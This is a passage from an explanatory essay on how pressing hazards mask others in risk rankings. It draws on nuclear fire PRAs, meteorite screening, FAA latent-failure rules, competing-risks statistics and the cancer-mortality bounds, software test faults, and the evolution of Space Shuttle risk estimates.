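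In this case the masking happens in the model, and a better estimate of A would correct it. Drouin and colleagues warn that cautious assumptions in one part of a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) can mask the significance of another, especially when engineers use the model to rank the parts of a system.

Simplified modelling can exaggerate a hazard relative to others that analysts have modelled in more detail, and fire is the standard example. To work out what a fire would disable, analysts need to know which cables run through each room, and tracing cables takes a lot of work. To reduce that work, they may assume that some of the plant's safety systems won't function. They may also use simple fire models that leave out the effect of extinguishing systems. Both shortcuts increase the estimated risk from fire.

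Drouin and colleagues advise analysts to identify pessimistic assumptions and assess how they affect the result. If these assumptions push the estimated total risk over a limit, a more realistic analysis may bring it down. They also recommend giving decision-makers the result for each hazard alongside the total, and they caution against simply adding importance measures from separate models of fire, earthquakes and internal faults.

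The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found the same problem in several countries. Its *Risk Aggregation for Nuclear Installations* (2021) reports that the parts of a full assessment typically differ a great deal in how realistic they are. These differences can skew the combined picture, so analysts should account for them both when combining the results and when explaining the results to decision-makers.

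Saunders and Burns (2014), in *Characterizing Fire PRA Quantitative Models*, measured how large the effect can be by replacing ten kinds of cautious assumption in the fire PRAs of three American nuclear plants, first one at a time and then together. The table shows how four of these changes affected the core damage frequency from fire.

| Change to the model | Plant 1 | Plant 2 | Plant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
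| Fires in electrical cabinets release less heat | −69% | −72% | −34% |
| Different types of cabinet have different fire risks | −65% | −8% | −12% |
| Plant staff keep fires from spreading through a room | −64% | −1% | −4% |
| Operators make no more errors than in non-fire accidents | −46% | −13% | −13% |

Together, the changes cut the calculated fire risk by up to about a factor of ten and altered the ranking. At one plant, a fire in material brought in temporarily accounted for about 5% of the original fire risk and about 40% of the revised one. If the total there fell tenfold, that scenario's own frequency fell by only a fifth. It rose in the ranking because the estimates for other fires fell. Saunders and Burns also found that the original assumptions could hide the importance of low-voltage panels and motor-control cabinets.

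These results show that the ranking depends heavily on the assumptions, but they don't establish that the lowest estimate is correct. Some of the changes were generous, such as counting a fire as the start of an accident only if the analysts knew what its damage would do. Saunders and Burns also worked for the consultancy that developed the method of treating cabinets by type, a method the NRC had declined to endorse for regulatory use. Still, a plant manager would want to know that a scenario might make up 40% of the fire risk before dismissing it as only 5%.

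### Meteorites and very safe reactors

A low ranking can also keep a hazard out of a probabilistic risk assessment. Before analysts model an external hazard in detail, they make a rough estimate of its risk and screen the hazard out if the estimate is low enough. For older reactors, the usual threshold is a core damage frequency of one in a million a year. Under Nuclear Regulatory Commission guidance, plants with a lower total risk should lower the threshold accordingly.

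*Screening of Other External Hazards* (Fiely, Gaussa et al., 2026) puts the risk from faults inside new nuclear plants at about one in a million a year, which lowers the threshold for screening out other hazards to one in 100 million. Meteorites, solar flares and volcanic super-eruptions then become hard to screen out, although they are no more frequent than before.

The AP1000, a reactor designed by Westinghouse, has a core damage frequency of 22 events per ten million years: 4 from internal faults, 2 from floods, 7 from fires and 9 from earthquakes. Fiely and colleagues estimate that a meteorite would damage a given site about 0.6 times in the same period. That is far below the old threshold of 10 but six times the new one of 0.1.

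The estimate comes from multiplying the frequency of impacts of each size by the share of the Earth's surface from which the blast would reach the plant. It assumes that a 100-mile-an-hour wind would damage the plant, which is pessimistic for a modern reactor. About half of the total comes from objects between 25 and 50 metres across.

Fiely and colleagues count objects over 1.5 km only if they land within 1,350 km of the plant, though they acknowledge that an impact of this size would affect the whole planet. Without that restriction, the figure for these objects alone would be 7 in ten million years. The designers have made internal faults rarer than such a worldwide catastrophe.

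Solar flares also reach the new threshold. A strong one might knock out the electricity grid about once in 50 years, and a new reactor that loses grid power has roughly a one in a million chance of core damage. Multiplying the two gives about 0.2 core damage events per ten million years.

Fiely and colleagues offer three ways out:

- Analysts could set the threshold at 1% of the risk from all hazards instead of 1% of the risk from internal faults. For the AP1000 the threshold would then be about 0.2 in ten million years, which is still too low to screen out meteorites on the rough estimate.
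- They could stop refining estimates for events that would destroy any plant, whatever its design, since the result could not help anyone to improve the design.
- They could leave out events that would devastate a continent or the whole world, because a reactor accident would add little to the harm.

The last proposal resembles an argument from masking, since the people whom the reactor might harm would already be dead or in desperate trouble. It would solve only a small part of the meteorite problem, because objects over 1.5 km make up about an eighth of the estimate. Fiely and colleagues accept that the remainder would still exceed the threshold.

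Everyone who wrote the paper works for Westinghouse, which would save money on analysis if the NRC relaxed the rule, but their complaint is reasonable. The faults of older reactors never masked meteorites in the strong sense, because a plant with a core damage frequency of one in 10,000 per year gets through almost every year undamaged, and a meteorite could strike it in any of those years. The meteorite risk is the same at older and newer reactors, but it makes up a larger share of the total at newer ones. Shares are useful for ranking risks, but whether the top risk deserves any money depends on its absolute size and on what anyone could do about it. There is still some reason to estimate the meteorite risk once, because designers who have removed most of the ordinary risk should know what is left.

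### How aircraft rules limit hidden failures

A hidden failure needs different treatment because it matters only when something else fails. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) tightened the rules for these failures, which the agency calls latent. For large aircraft, it still requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe and that any combination of failures that could cause one is extremely improbable, meaning a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour or less.

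That second requirement is an average over many flights, so a design can meet it even if some aircraft fly for long periods at higher risk. Suppose a backup has failed unnoticed on one aircraft in ten, and the main part fails once in 100 million flight hours. Multiplying the two gives one in a billion per flight hour, so the design passes. But on a tenth of the fleet, a failure of the main part alone would cause a disaster.

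The new rule adds conditions for catastrophes that need only two failures, at least one of which could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must first show that adding another layer of protection is impractical. The probability that the hidden failure is present must also be no more than 1 in 1,000. If it is present, the probability of a second failure that causes the catastrophe must be no more than about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour. A design exactly at both limits would have a combined probability of 1 in 100 million per flight hour, so one of the two probabilities would have to be ten times lower to meet the older requirement.

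A hidden failure and a second failure together caused the crash of Lauda Air Flight 004. The FAA then ordered airlines to fit a third lock to the thrust reversers, which redirect an engine's thrust to slow the aircraft after landing. With the third lock, a repeat of the accident would have required three failures.

Where a hidden failure remains possible, the time between inspections matters as much as the failure rate. MathPages' *Quantifying Latent Risk* gives the example of a fault that arises seven times in the life of a fleet. If mechanics check for it every 10 flights, the fleet makes about 70 flights with the fault present. If they check every 10,000 flights, it makes 70,000, although the fault arises no more often.

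The chance that a hidden failure is present just before a check, if small, is roughly its hourly rate multiplied by the hours since the last check. A backup that fails once in 100,000 flight hours would need a check every 100 hours to stay within the limit of 1 in 1,000. The FAA now requires manufacturers to list the necessary checks among an aircraft's mandatory limitations. The agency illustrates the importance of these checks with Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed in 2000, killing all 88 people on board, after a poorly lubricated part of the tail controls wore out.

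The limit on the second failure, like risk achievement worth, is based on the risk that remains when a part is assumed to have failed. Birnbaum importance quantifies the difference between a backup and a masked hazard. Suppose a main pump and its backup each fail with a probability of 0.01, and the system fails only if both do. The backup's Birnbaum importance is 0.01, the chance that the main pump fails. Making the main pump ten times less likely to fail lowers the backup's importance to 0.001, whereas repairing the rocket engine raises the importance of the heat shield, the masked hazard.

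A similar rule for masked hazards would require engineers to assume the pressing hazard is gone and limit the risk that remains. The heat shield would fail this test because it would destroy half of the rockets with repaired engines. Engineers could apply the test long before the engine repair was ready if they had some estimate of how the shield would perform.

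## Estimating a hazard that has had no chance to occur

To find the heat shield's underlying risk, the engineers need to know how many of the 90 rockets lost during ascent had a shield that would have failed. If that number is k, the underlying risk is (5 + k) ÷ 100, because another 5 rockets burned up at re-entry.

If engine faults and shield faults are independent, k is about 45, which gives the 50% in the original example. If the engineers assume nothing about the 90 lost rockets, k could be anything from 0 to 90, which gives the range of 5% to 95%.

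Launching more rockets of the same design does not narrow this range. After 10,000 launches with the same proportions, 9,000 shields would be untested and the limits would still be 5% and 95%. More launches would improve only the estimate that assumes independence. Five failures in ten re-entries give a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 81%, while 500 failures in 1,000 give one of about 47% to 53%. Without that assumption, the narrower interval applies only to shields on rockets that survive ascent, because the shields on other rockets may be better or worse.

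### Why a good fit proves nothing

*A nonidentifiability aspect of the problem of competing risks* (Tsiatis, 1975) proved the general theorem behind this problem, which is that independent hazards can reproduce any set of recorded ages and causes of death. In the paper's imagined experiment, each animal has a "potential survival time" for every risk, the age at which it would die if it faced only that risk. The animal dies at the earliest of these ages, and the experimenter records that age and the cause. Many different joint distributions of the potential survival times would produce the same records.

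The proof constructs the independent version by using d'Alembert's method to calculate each cause's hazard rate from the deaths and survivors at each age. It then treats that rate as the one the animals would face if that cause acted alone. Multiplying the resulting survival curves for all the causes reproduces the original records exactly, whether or not the real causes were independent.

Tsiatis pointed out that a model that assumes independence can match the recorded deaths without the match being evidence for independence. Researchers who made that assumption had often been pleased when their models matched.

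He also gave an example, not meant to be realistic, of how large the error can be. Two diseases have constant underlying hazard rates of 0.1 and 0.2 per unit of time, but animals that resist one tend to be vulnerable to the other. If this link is moderate, 37% of animals would survive the first ten units of time if exposed only to the less dangerous disease. A researcher who assumed independence would calculate 14%, even from flawless data. This estimate is too low because the animals still alive at later ages have resisted the more dangerous disease, so they are more vulnerable to the less dangerous one than the whole population was.

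Standard software for survival analysis can hide the problem because it often treats a death from another cause as censoring, as if observation of that patient had simply stopped early. *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data* explains that this gives a valid hazard rate in the presence of the other causes, but does not by itself answer a "what if?" question, such as how many patients would die of cancer if nobody died of heart disease.

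### Peterson's bounds

Even without any assumption about how the hazards are linked, the records put limits on the underlying risk. The statistician Arthur Peterson published these limits in 1976. For any date,

observed risk ≤ underlying risk ≤ observed risk + risk of loss from all other causes.

The lower limit holds because everyone the hazard killed by that date would still have died of it without the other hazards. The upper limit assumes that everyone the other hazards killed would otherwise have died of this one by then.

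*Bounds in Competing Risks Models and the War on Cancer* (Honoré and Lleras-Muney, 2004) gives an example in which heart disease has killed 15% of a population by age 60 and cancer has killed 10%. The underlying risk of dying of cancer by that age is then between 10% and 25%. The gap between these limits equals the share of people who died of something else, so Peterson's bounds are tight when competing hazards are weak but nearly useless when a pressing hazard masks the one being estimated.

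Sometimes the sequence of failures narrows the bounds a little. *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other* shows that, for a machine with two failure modes, some curves between Peterson's limits are impossible. If 3% of machines fail through worn bearings during their second year, the underlying risk from bearings must rise by at least three percentage points during that year, so a curve that stays flat over that period is wrong even if it lies between the limits throughout.

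### The war on cancer

The United States faced this estimation problem after President Nixon declared war on cancer in 1971. Age-adjusted cancer mortality was 198.7 per 100,000 people in 1973, rose to 213 in 1993, and returned to 198.6 in 2000. Many observers concluded that the war had failed. Over the same period, deaths from cardiovascular disease (heart disease and strokes) fell sharply, leaving more people alive to get cancer, and perhaps people who were more prone to it.

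To find out how much progress this had hidden, Honoré and Lleras-Muney combined death certificates with census counts for 1970, 1980, 1990 and 2000. They studied white and black men and women aged 45 to 80, each group separately, and sorted deaths into cancer, cardiovascular disease and all other causes. In 1970, cardiovascular disease caused between 55% and 70% of deaths, depending on the group. Peterson's bounds on cancer survival were too wide to show whether it had improved between 1970 and 2000.

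Honoré and Lleras-Muney then assumed that, between two census years, the potential time until death from cancer had been multiplied by one constant and the potential time until death from cardiovascular disease by another. A constant of 1.10 for cancer means that everyone's potential time until death from cancer grew by 10%. They assumed that both diseases were independent of all other causes of death, but not that they were independent of each other.

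This narrows the bounds because one joint distribution, stretched by the two constants, has to fit the records of both years. A computer tries many pairs of constants and uses linear programming to check whether any joint distribution would fit. If no pair allows an exact fit, it keeps the pairs that come closest.

From 1970 to 2000, time until death from cancer increased by about 6% for white men and 9% for white women, according to a calculation that assumed independence. Without that assumption, the estimated increase was about 10% for white men and between 15% and 20% for white women. The change from 6% to 10% is less than a doubling, although the 2004 paper describes the improvements as more than doubling for all groups. The estimates for black men and women also rose, but they are less reliable because of errors in recorded ages and census counts.

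Lung cancer shows the problem more clearly, because smoking causes both lung cancer and heart disease. When the risks were assumed to be independent, the time until death from lung cancer appeared to have fallen in every group, by up to 15%. Without that assumption, it had risen by 17% for white men and 13% for white women.

Dropping the independence assumption does not always make progress look larger. Honoré and Lleras-Muney (2006), in *Supplement to "Bounds in Competing Risks Models and the War on Cancer"*, estimate the following increases in the time until death for all cancers except lung cancer, rounded to the nearest percentage point.

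| Group and period | Assuming independence | Without independence |
|---|---|---|
| White men, 1970–1990 | 13% | 4% |
| White men, 1970–2000 | 8% | 24–25% |
| White women, 1970–1990 | 24–25% | 24–25% |
| White women, 1970–2000 | 33–35% | 46% |

The narrow ranges in the right-hand column depend heavily on the assumed constants. When Honoré and Lleras-Muney still assumed a constant for cancer but allowed cardiovascular disease to change in any way, the cancer constant (with lung cancer included) could be anywhere from 0.65 to 2.12 for white men between 1970 and 2000. This means the time until death from cancer might have fallen by a third or more than doubled. Each year's data covered about 40 million white men, so a larger sample would hardly have helped.

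The results also depend on how close a fit the method requires. Allowing for a small sampling error widened the estimated gain for white men to between 11% and 25%. Kim (2023), in *Partially identifying competing risks models*, re-examined the trends with more data and a different method of calculating the bounds, and found different patterns.

Some medical evidence supports the progress that Honoré and Lleras-Muney found. Doctors began to offer mammograms routinely in the 1970s, and treatments for several cancers improved in the 1980s and 1990s. The timing broadly matches the estimates, which show women gaining in every decade and men mostly in the 1990s. Honoré and Lleras-Muney acknowledge that changes in people's habits may also have contributed.

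Dropping the assumption of independence barely changed the estimates for cardiovascular disease, especially for white men. Cardiovascular disease was the largest risk, so other causes had removed relatively few of the people it would have killed. In general, records give a fairly good estimate of a pressing hazard but a poor estimate of the hazards it masks. The rocket fleet is an extreme case of this contrast. Every rocket goes through ascent, so the engine's underlying risk is the 90% that the engineers observed.

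### Getting past the pressing hazard

Better evidence about a masked hazard has to come from cases the pressing hazard did not remove, or from the remains of those it did. If the engineers recovered the shields of 30 of the 90 lost rockets and found 10 bad and 20 sound, they would know of 15 bad shields and 25 sound ones in the fleet. The underlying risk would be between 15% and 75%, whatever the condition of the other 60.

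Inspecting wreckage works only if engineers can distinguish a shield that would have failed from one that the explosion damaged. Doctors have a similar difficulty at autopsy, because a man who dies of heart disease may also have a small prostate tumour that might never have killed him.

A more direct method is to test the part alone. The engineers could heat spare shields in a furnace. They should choose the shields at random from those built for the fleet, because shields from returned rockets have already passed one test. If 20 random shields all survive, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 14%. The test must also reproduce the flight conditions that affect the shield. If the vibration of ascent loosens tiles, a shield fresh from the factory could pass in the furnace and fail in flight.

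To include such effects, engineers can remove the pressing hazard from a few complete trials, for example by launching the ship on another company's reliable booster. Choosing the ships at random matters too, since a manager might otherwise reserve the expensive booster for the best-built ships. These trials measure the underlying risk with that booster, which may differ from the risk with the repaired engine if the two strain the ship differently.

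A partial engine repair also narrows Peterson's bounds on the shield's underlying risk. If an improved engine destroys 20 of 100 rockets instead of 90, and 40 of the 80 that reach re-entry burn up, the bounds are 40% and 60%. Engineers who repair an engine in stages can therefore learn about the shield after each repair if they record what happens at re-entry.

Statisticians can sometimes get a similar benefit from existing differences between cases. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which explanatory variables make the underlying risks identifiable. If light payloads put less strain on the engine, for example, the engineers could compare flights with lighter and lighter payloads until almost every rocket survived ascent. They would need a wide enough range of payloads and would have to know how payload affects the shield. Honoré and Lleras-Muney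 explain why this approach does not suit death certificates, which contain only categories such as sex, race and marital status, because heart disease occurs in every category.

When a failure would take too long to appear, engineers can increase the stress. They might run a component at 100°C until it fails after 1,000 hours, and assume that its life doubles with every 10-degree reduction in temperature. They would then estimate a life of 32,000 hours at 50°C. If each reduction multiplied its life by only 1.8, the estimate would be about 19,000 hours, so a modest error in the assumed factor has a large effect. Heat may also cause a different failure first, which would mask the one being studied.

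Near misses provide evidence without a special trial. The shields on the five returned rockets did not fail, but their tiles may be burned almost through. If engineers know how much damage a shield can take, they can use the depth of the burns to estimate how close the other rockets came to failing. Counting the five flights simply as successes would lose that information.

Physical models are most useful when nobody can run a full trial. The engineers can calculate how hot each tile gets and compare this with the temperature at which it fails. They need the right mechanism as well as accurate inputs, since a model of melting tiles does not cover tiles that fall off. They can also check a model against the ten rockets that reached re-entry. Five of the ten shields failed, so a model that predicts one failure in a thousand cannot be right for those flights.

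### Faults that stop a software test

In software testing, one fault masks another when it stops a test before the test reaches the second fault. Suppose a team runs 400 automated tests of an online shop, and a login fault stops 380 of them. Of the 20 that continue to the payment page, one fails because the program handles dates incorrectly. If the two faults are independent, the date fault will cause about 20 failures once the login works, though it appears trivial now because it has caused only one failure in 400 tests. Without the assumption of independence, the number of failures could be anything from 1 to 381.

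The team can find the real number much more easily than the rocket engineers can, because a programmer can repair the login and rerun the same 380 tests with the same inputs, while a rocket flies only once. The rerun shows what would have happened in each case if the login had worked, so the team doesn't have to assume independence.

The team need not wait for the repair, either. They can replace the login with a stub, a short piece of code that always returns a valid user, or start each test from a saved state in which the customer has already logged in. Both methods depend on a realistic substitute. If the stub returns a customer with no address, the payment page may fail for a reason that would never occur in real use. It may also miss faults that depend on information passed on by the real login. (Testers of AI models face the same difficulty when a model fails an early step of a long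 task.)

A fault that rarely causes trouble needs different treatment from one that another fault masks. In 1984, Edward Adams of IBM published estimates of how often individual defects caused problems for users of large programs. He estimated that about a third of the defects would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running time. Most of the benefit of installing fixes in advance came from a small number of defects that caused frequent problems and that users found early. For most defects found after the code had been used for hundreds of months, Adams thought the typical user would do better to wait for a problem before installing the fix, partly because fixes can introduce new faults.

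His conclusion applies to code that has run, and a short calculation shows why that condition matters. Suppose a fault would cause failures at a constant rate λ, and programmers remove it after its first failure. After a running time T, the fault is still present with probability e^(−λT), so its expected contribution to the failure rate is λe^(−λT). This is largest when λ = 1/T, where it equals 1 ÷ (eT), with e about 2.718. If the code began with N such faults, their combined expected contribution is therefore at most N ÷ (eT).

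With 20 initial faults and 10,000 hours of use, the limit is one failure in about 1,360 hours. But if the payment code ran for only 100 of those hours because of the login fault, the limit for 20 faults in the payment code is one failure in about 14 hours. The team should therefore count how long each part of the program has run, rather than how long the program has been in service. Many programming tools can record which lines of code a test reaches, which can help the team spot code that has produced no failures only because it has hardly run.

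### Ranking with a range

Some numbers in the ranking are certain even when the underlying risk is known only as a range. While the engine fault remains, repairing the shield saves exactly 5 rockets per hundred, whatever the condition of the 90 shields that never reached re-entry. The number of rockets lost after an engine repair is uncertain because it depends on how many of those 90 shields would fail, so the value of the engine repair is uncertain too.

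| Bad shields among the 90 lost rockets | Underlying risk of the shield | Saved by repairing the engine first | Saved by then repairing the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 90 | 5 |
| 45 | 50% | 45 | 50 |
| 90 | 95% | 0 | 95 |

Repairing both always saves 95 rockets, so the engineers can justify a budget for the two repairs before they know how much of the benefit comes from each. But if they have money only for the engine, they might save 90 rockets or none.

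When one project competes with another, the engineers should calculate its value at both ends of the range. If it ranks the same at both ends, a better estimate would make no difference. Even wide ranges can support a clear comparison. Honoré and Lleras-Muney estimate that, given the decline in cardiovascular disease, progress against cancer from 1970 to 2000 raised the chance that a white man of 45 would live past 75 by between 2.7 and 10.8 percentage points. Without that decline, they estimate that the same progress would have raised it by at most 2.2 points. If their assumption about constants holds, progress against cancer was worth more once cardiovascular disease had declined, even though its exact value is unclear.

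If the position does change, the engineers can look for the value that changes it. Suppose that, once the engine works, a new shield would cost as much as a repair to another fleet that would save 20 rockets. The shield should come first if the underlying risk it addresses is above 20%. Someone who must enter a single number before any tests should average the possible risks, weighted by plausibility, because the number of rockets saved is proportional to the risk. Entering 95% as a precaution would repeat the mistake of the fire models, in which pessimistic figures for one hazard pushed others down the list.

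A small test might settle which to put first. If the underlying risk were 20% or more, 14 randomly chosen shields would all survive a realistic furnace test less than 5% of the time, so 14 passes would be a good reason to put the other fleet first. If seven failed, the new heat shield should come first, whether the underlying risk was 40% or 60%.

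## How the Space Shuttle's risk ranking changed over thirty years

NASA flew the Space Shuttle from April 1981 to July 2011 and revised its risk estimates many times. The vehicle had a winged orbiter with three main engines, a large external fuel tank and two solid rocket boosters. Two accidents each killed a crew of seven. In January 1986, hot gas leaked past the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of Challenger's boosters, and the fuel tank ruptured. In February 2003, Columbia broke up during re-entry because a piece of the tank's insulating foam had punctured its left wing during launch.

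Engineers knew before the Challenger accident that O-rings could leak, and before the Columbia accident that foam could damage the orbiter, but NASA underestimated both dangers. The Shuttle is therefore a useful case for distinguishing hazards that rank low because more pressing ones hide them from hazards that rank low because their risk was underestimated.

### The early estimates

Before Challenger, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) quotes both figures from a Florida Today report. At the managers' rate, NASA could expect to lose one Shuttle in about 270 years of daily launches.

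Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001) report that NASA's experts had also put the chance of a booster failure at 1 in 100,000 without formally analysing the system. They trace the agency's distrust of such analysis to the Apollo programme, when analysts allowed for uncertainty by using cautious values instead of averages. The resulting pessimistic estimates discouraged NASA from adopting the method. Cautious inputs also distorted the rankings in the nuclear fire models, and at NASA they helped stop numerical ranking for years.

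*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) collects other figures produced by outside analysts and later by NASA itself.

| Date | Basis of the estimate | Chance of losing the crew |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Engineering judgement (J. H. Wiggins Co.) | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983 | The same approach with more failure data (Weatherwax) | 1 in 35 |
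| 1995 | NASA's first in-house PRA, limited to ascent, entry and landing | 1 in 131 |
| 1998 | Similar, but without linking the parts of the vehicle | 1 in 234 |
| 2003–2010 | Full PRAs | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |

Using more data made Weatherwax's estimate almost 30 times the top of Wiggins's range. Much of the later change came from differences in what analysts included. The 1998 analysis, for example, treated the vehicle's elements separately, although both accidents began in one element and damaged another.

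A higher risk estimate can reflect better knowledge of a vehicle rather than greater danger. NASA's estimate rose after the Columbia accident, and a spokesman told The New York Times (2005) that this was because the agency understood the craft better.

### A list of critical parts

In the early years, NASA looked for dangerous parts mainly through a failure modes and effects analysis. Engineers listed the ways each piece of flight hardware could fail and the worst effect of each failure. If the worst effect was loss of life or of the vehicle, they classed the part as Criticality 1, or 1R if it had a backup. Parts whose failure could at worst cause loss of the mission were Criticality 2 or 2R. These parts made up the Critical Items List. NASA policy forbade flying with such parts, so each one needed a waiver and a written rationale for keeping it.

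After Challenger, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science and engineering, audited this process. The committee's report, *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988), concluded that the rationales served to justify accepting designs as they were, and found little emphasis on creative ways to eliminate the failures.

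The list was also a poor guide to priorities. A category based on the worst case ignores likelihood, so all Criticality 1 parts tie, just as parts without backups tie on risk achievement worth. A joint that had leaked on several flights could rank the same as a part that had never had a problem. NASA defined risk as a "qualitative" chance of loss, in a definition the National Research Council quotes.

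In May 1987, a NASA representative showed the committee a method for prioritizing items on the list, and the agency later issued a modified version. The committee responded with its own procedure, *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, using Challenger's booster joints as the worked example. It wanted NASA to add quantitative measures of relative risk to its largely qualitative methods.

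NASA still rated risks in words long afterwards. NASASpaceflight's *NASA balancing the risk matrix* (2006) reports that managers decided to launch Discovery that July despite a rating of "probable/catastrophic", which technically ruled out a launch. The main concern was foam again. Wayne Hale, a Shuttle manager, wanted to modify the tank in stages and use flight data to support each stage. The rating could not show how much risk each stage would remove, which managers needed to know to choose between flying and waiting.

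### Recalculating the risk of past flights

*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used NASA's latest PRA, which drew on thirty years of flights and the lessons of both accidents, to estimate how dangerous the earlier Shuttles had been. The analysts adjusted the model to match the Shuttle's design at each of a series of milestone flights, then recalculated the chance of losing the crew and vehicle.

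The correct figure for the first flight is 1 in 12. *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015) cites the page of the study that gives this figure, and Benjamin and colleagues reproduce a table from the study with the same total. The newspaper report of February 2011 instead gave odds of 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights.

The 1 in 9 figure may apply only to the fifth through ninth flights, and the newspaper may have applied it to all nine by mistake. The first four flights carried two astronauts with ejection seats, and *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2013), a journal article on the same work, lists disabling the seats among the changes that raised the risk.

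| Stage | Estimated chance of losing crew and vehicle |
|---|---|
| First flight, 1981 | 1 in 12 |
| Tenth to 25th flights, ending with Challenger | 1 in 10 |
| After the Challenger redesign, 1988 | About 40% lower, or roughly 1 in 17 |
| After a change in how NASA applied foam, 1998 | About 80% higher than just before |
| Return to flight after Columbia, 2005 | About 35% lower than just before the accident |
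| Flight STS-133, 2011 | 1 in 90 |

Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk changed in steps, although engineers often expect a new vehicle's risk to fall smoothly as it flies more. The risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights because NASA had not dealt with the main causes. The large reductions came only after accidents had made those causes obvious.

The risk could also go up. In 1998, NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam to comply with a workplace-safety directive, and more debris began to hit the orbiter. The unpublished analysis that gave 1 in 234, the most favourable of NASA's own PRA results, dates from the same year.

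The retrospective figures are uncertain. If the risk of losing a shuttle was 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each flight after that, NASA had about a 7% chance of completing the 24 flights before Challenger without a loss. NASA may have been lucky, or a model built with knowledge of both accidents may overstate the early danger.

John Shannon, the Shuttle programme manager in 2011, told Florida Today that "there was no way to know at the time" what the real risk was. The exact figure could not have been known, but Weatherwax's 1983 estimate was within a factor of four.

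### How much an early PRA would have missed

Two hazards dominated the recalculated risk of the first flight: debris striking the heat shield during ascent, and the catastrophic failure of a solid rocket booster. Further down the list came the explosive failure of a main engine, at 1 in 240, and a flight software error, which was seventh, at 1 in 600. (Both figures allow for the chance that the ejection seats would save the crew.)

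Benjamin and colleagues used this list to estimate the risk that a detailed PRA would have shown before the accidents. They kept most of Hamlin's figures but replaced the two for debris and boosters with the much lower values that analysts gave the improved Shuttle decades later. This lowered the total for the first flight from 1 in 12 to about 1 in 42, so the PRA would have missed about 70% of the risk. Just before Challenger's last flight, the actual risk was 1 in 10, about five times the PRA's figure of roughly 1 in 50. Before the 87th flight, it was about three times the PRA's figure.

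The factor of five assumes that analysts would have considered the original booster as safe as the redesigned one, with a failure risk of 1 in 1,500. But they had evidence that it was less safe. Johnson (2012), in *JSC Safety and Mission Assurance Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report*, lists gas-sealing anomalies in the boosters on 14 of the 24 flights before Challenger's last. A PRA that used those records would surely have given the boosters a higher risk, which would have made the factor smaller.

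Benjamin and colleagues nevertheless recommend that designers of new systems add a margin for unknown and underrated risks. They express it as a multiple of the calculated risk:

- For a design based on proven technology, with little time pressure and safety put first, the margin is about equal to the calculated risk.
- For a programme like the Shuttle, with new technology, significant time pressure and cost or schedule ranking at least level with safety, it is about four times the calculated risk.
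- For a programme under extreme time pressure, such as the early Soyuz family of rockets, it can be up to nine times.
- After about 125 flights, it can drop to zero if the risk has levelled off.

A Shuttle-like vehicle with a calculated risk of 1 in 500 should therefore be treated as having a risk of 1 in 100. The multiples are based on a handful of programmes, most of them in spaceflight. Benjamin and colleagues also fit a curve in which the total risk halves about every 40 flights. On that curve, the Shuttle's risk would have fallen by more than a third by flight 25, but Hamlin found almost no improvement. A programme that learns mainly from accidents may stay at its initial risk until its first accident.

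A margin of this kind helps a manager decide whether a vehicle is safe enough to fly, but it can't correct a ranking. Multiplying the total by five would have left the boosters and the foam in the same places on the list, even though they accounted for nearly all the missing risk.

### Did another hazard hide the O-rings and the foam?

Other hazards hid little of the danger from the booster seals and the foam. Even if those hazards had accounted for the whole early risk of 1 in 10, the seals and the foam could still have done harm on at least 90% of flights. The boosters also work at the very start of a flight, so few other failures could happen before a booster failure.

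Foam is a better candidate for masking because it strikes during ascent but the damage is most dangerous at re-entry, so a vehicle lost in between would never reveal that danger. But only one of the 112 flights before Columbia's last, Challenger's, ended in a loss. NASA's 2006 model put the chance of a loss at 1 in 270 during ascent and 1 in 909 in orbit. At those rates, losses before re-entry would have hidden about 0.5% of the danger at re-entry, compared with 90% in the rocket example.

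Both hazards had also appeared repeatedly. Johnson's list records seal anomalies on all ten flights immediately before Challenger's last, and heat-shield damage on several missions before the loss of Columbia. The worst of that damage was on STS-27 in 1988, when, according to Big Think, insulation from a booster gouged about 700 tiles and knocked one off.

Benjamin and colleagues blame the low ratings largely on overconfidence after earlier successes and on poorly validated models. The models of foam striking the wing's leading edge, for example, had not been checked over the full range of flight conditions. Loyd (2015) adds that NASA was still analysing data on foam impacts when Columbia flew and did not consider the impacts a serious hazard.

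The run of successes was weaker evidence of safety than it looked. NASA had an even chance of completing 24 flights without a loss if the risk per flight was 1 in 35, as Weatherwax estimated, and was almost certain to do so if it was 1 in 100,000, as the managers estimated. The clean record therefore favoured the managers' estimate by only about two to one, and the leaking seals should have counted heavily in favour of Weatherwax's.

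Engineers knew that the O-rings could fail at low temperatures, and NASA launched Challenger on a cold day. The seals were less dangerous on milder days. Mild weather therefore hid the risk in a way that resembles masking, but it was not a competing hazard, because the seals could destroy a vehicle even if no other hazard had been fixed first. NASA could have estimated the danger by testing joints at low temperatures.

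The Shuttle also carried faults that had never had a chance to do harm, some of them hidden. In September 1981, astronauts in a simulator were practising an emergency landing in Spain when all four of the main flight computers locked up. Orr, who worked on verifying the flight software, explains that the fault could be triggered only if all three main engines failed, with about a second between the last two failures. It had been on board during the first flight. More reliable engines would have made this fault less important.

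Masking would have been a serious problem for a fault that appeared only with age. Suppose a part of the orbiter became dangerous after 30 flights. If the risk of losing the orbiter were 1 in 10 per flight, it would have only a 4% chance of lasting that long, so the part would hardly matter. At a risk of 1 in 90, the chance would be 72%, and a known defect in the part would become a major concern. The seals and the foam were different because they could destroy a Shuttle on its first flight.

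### What moved to the top

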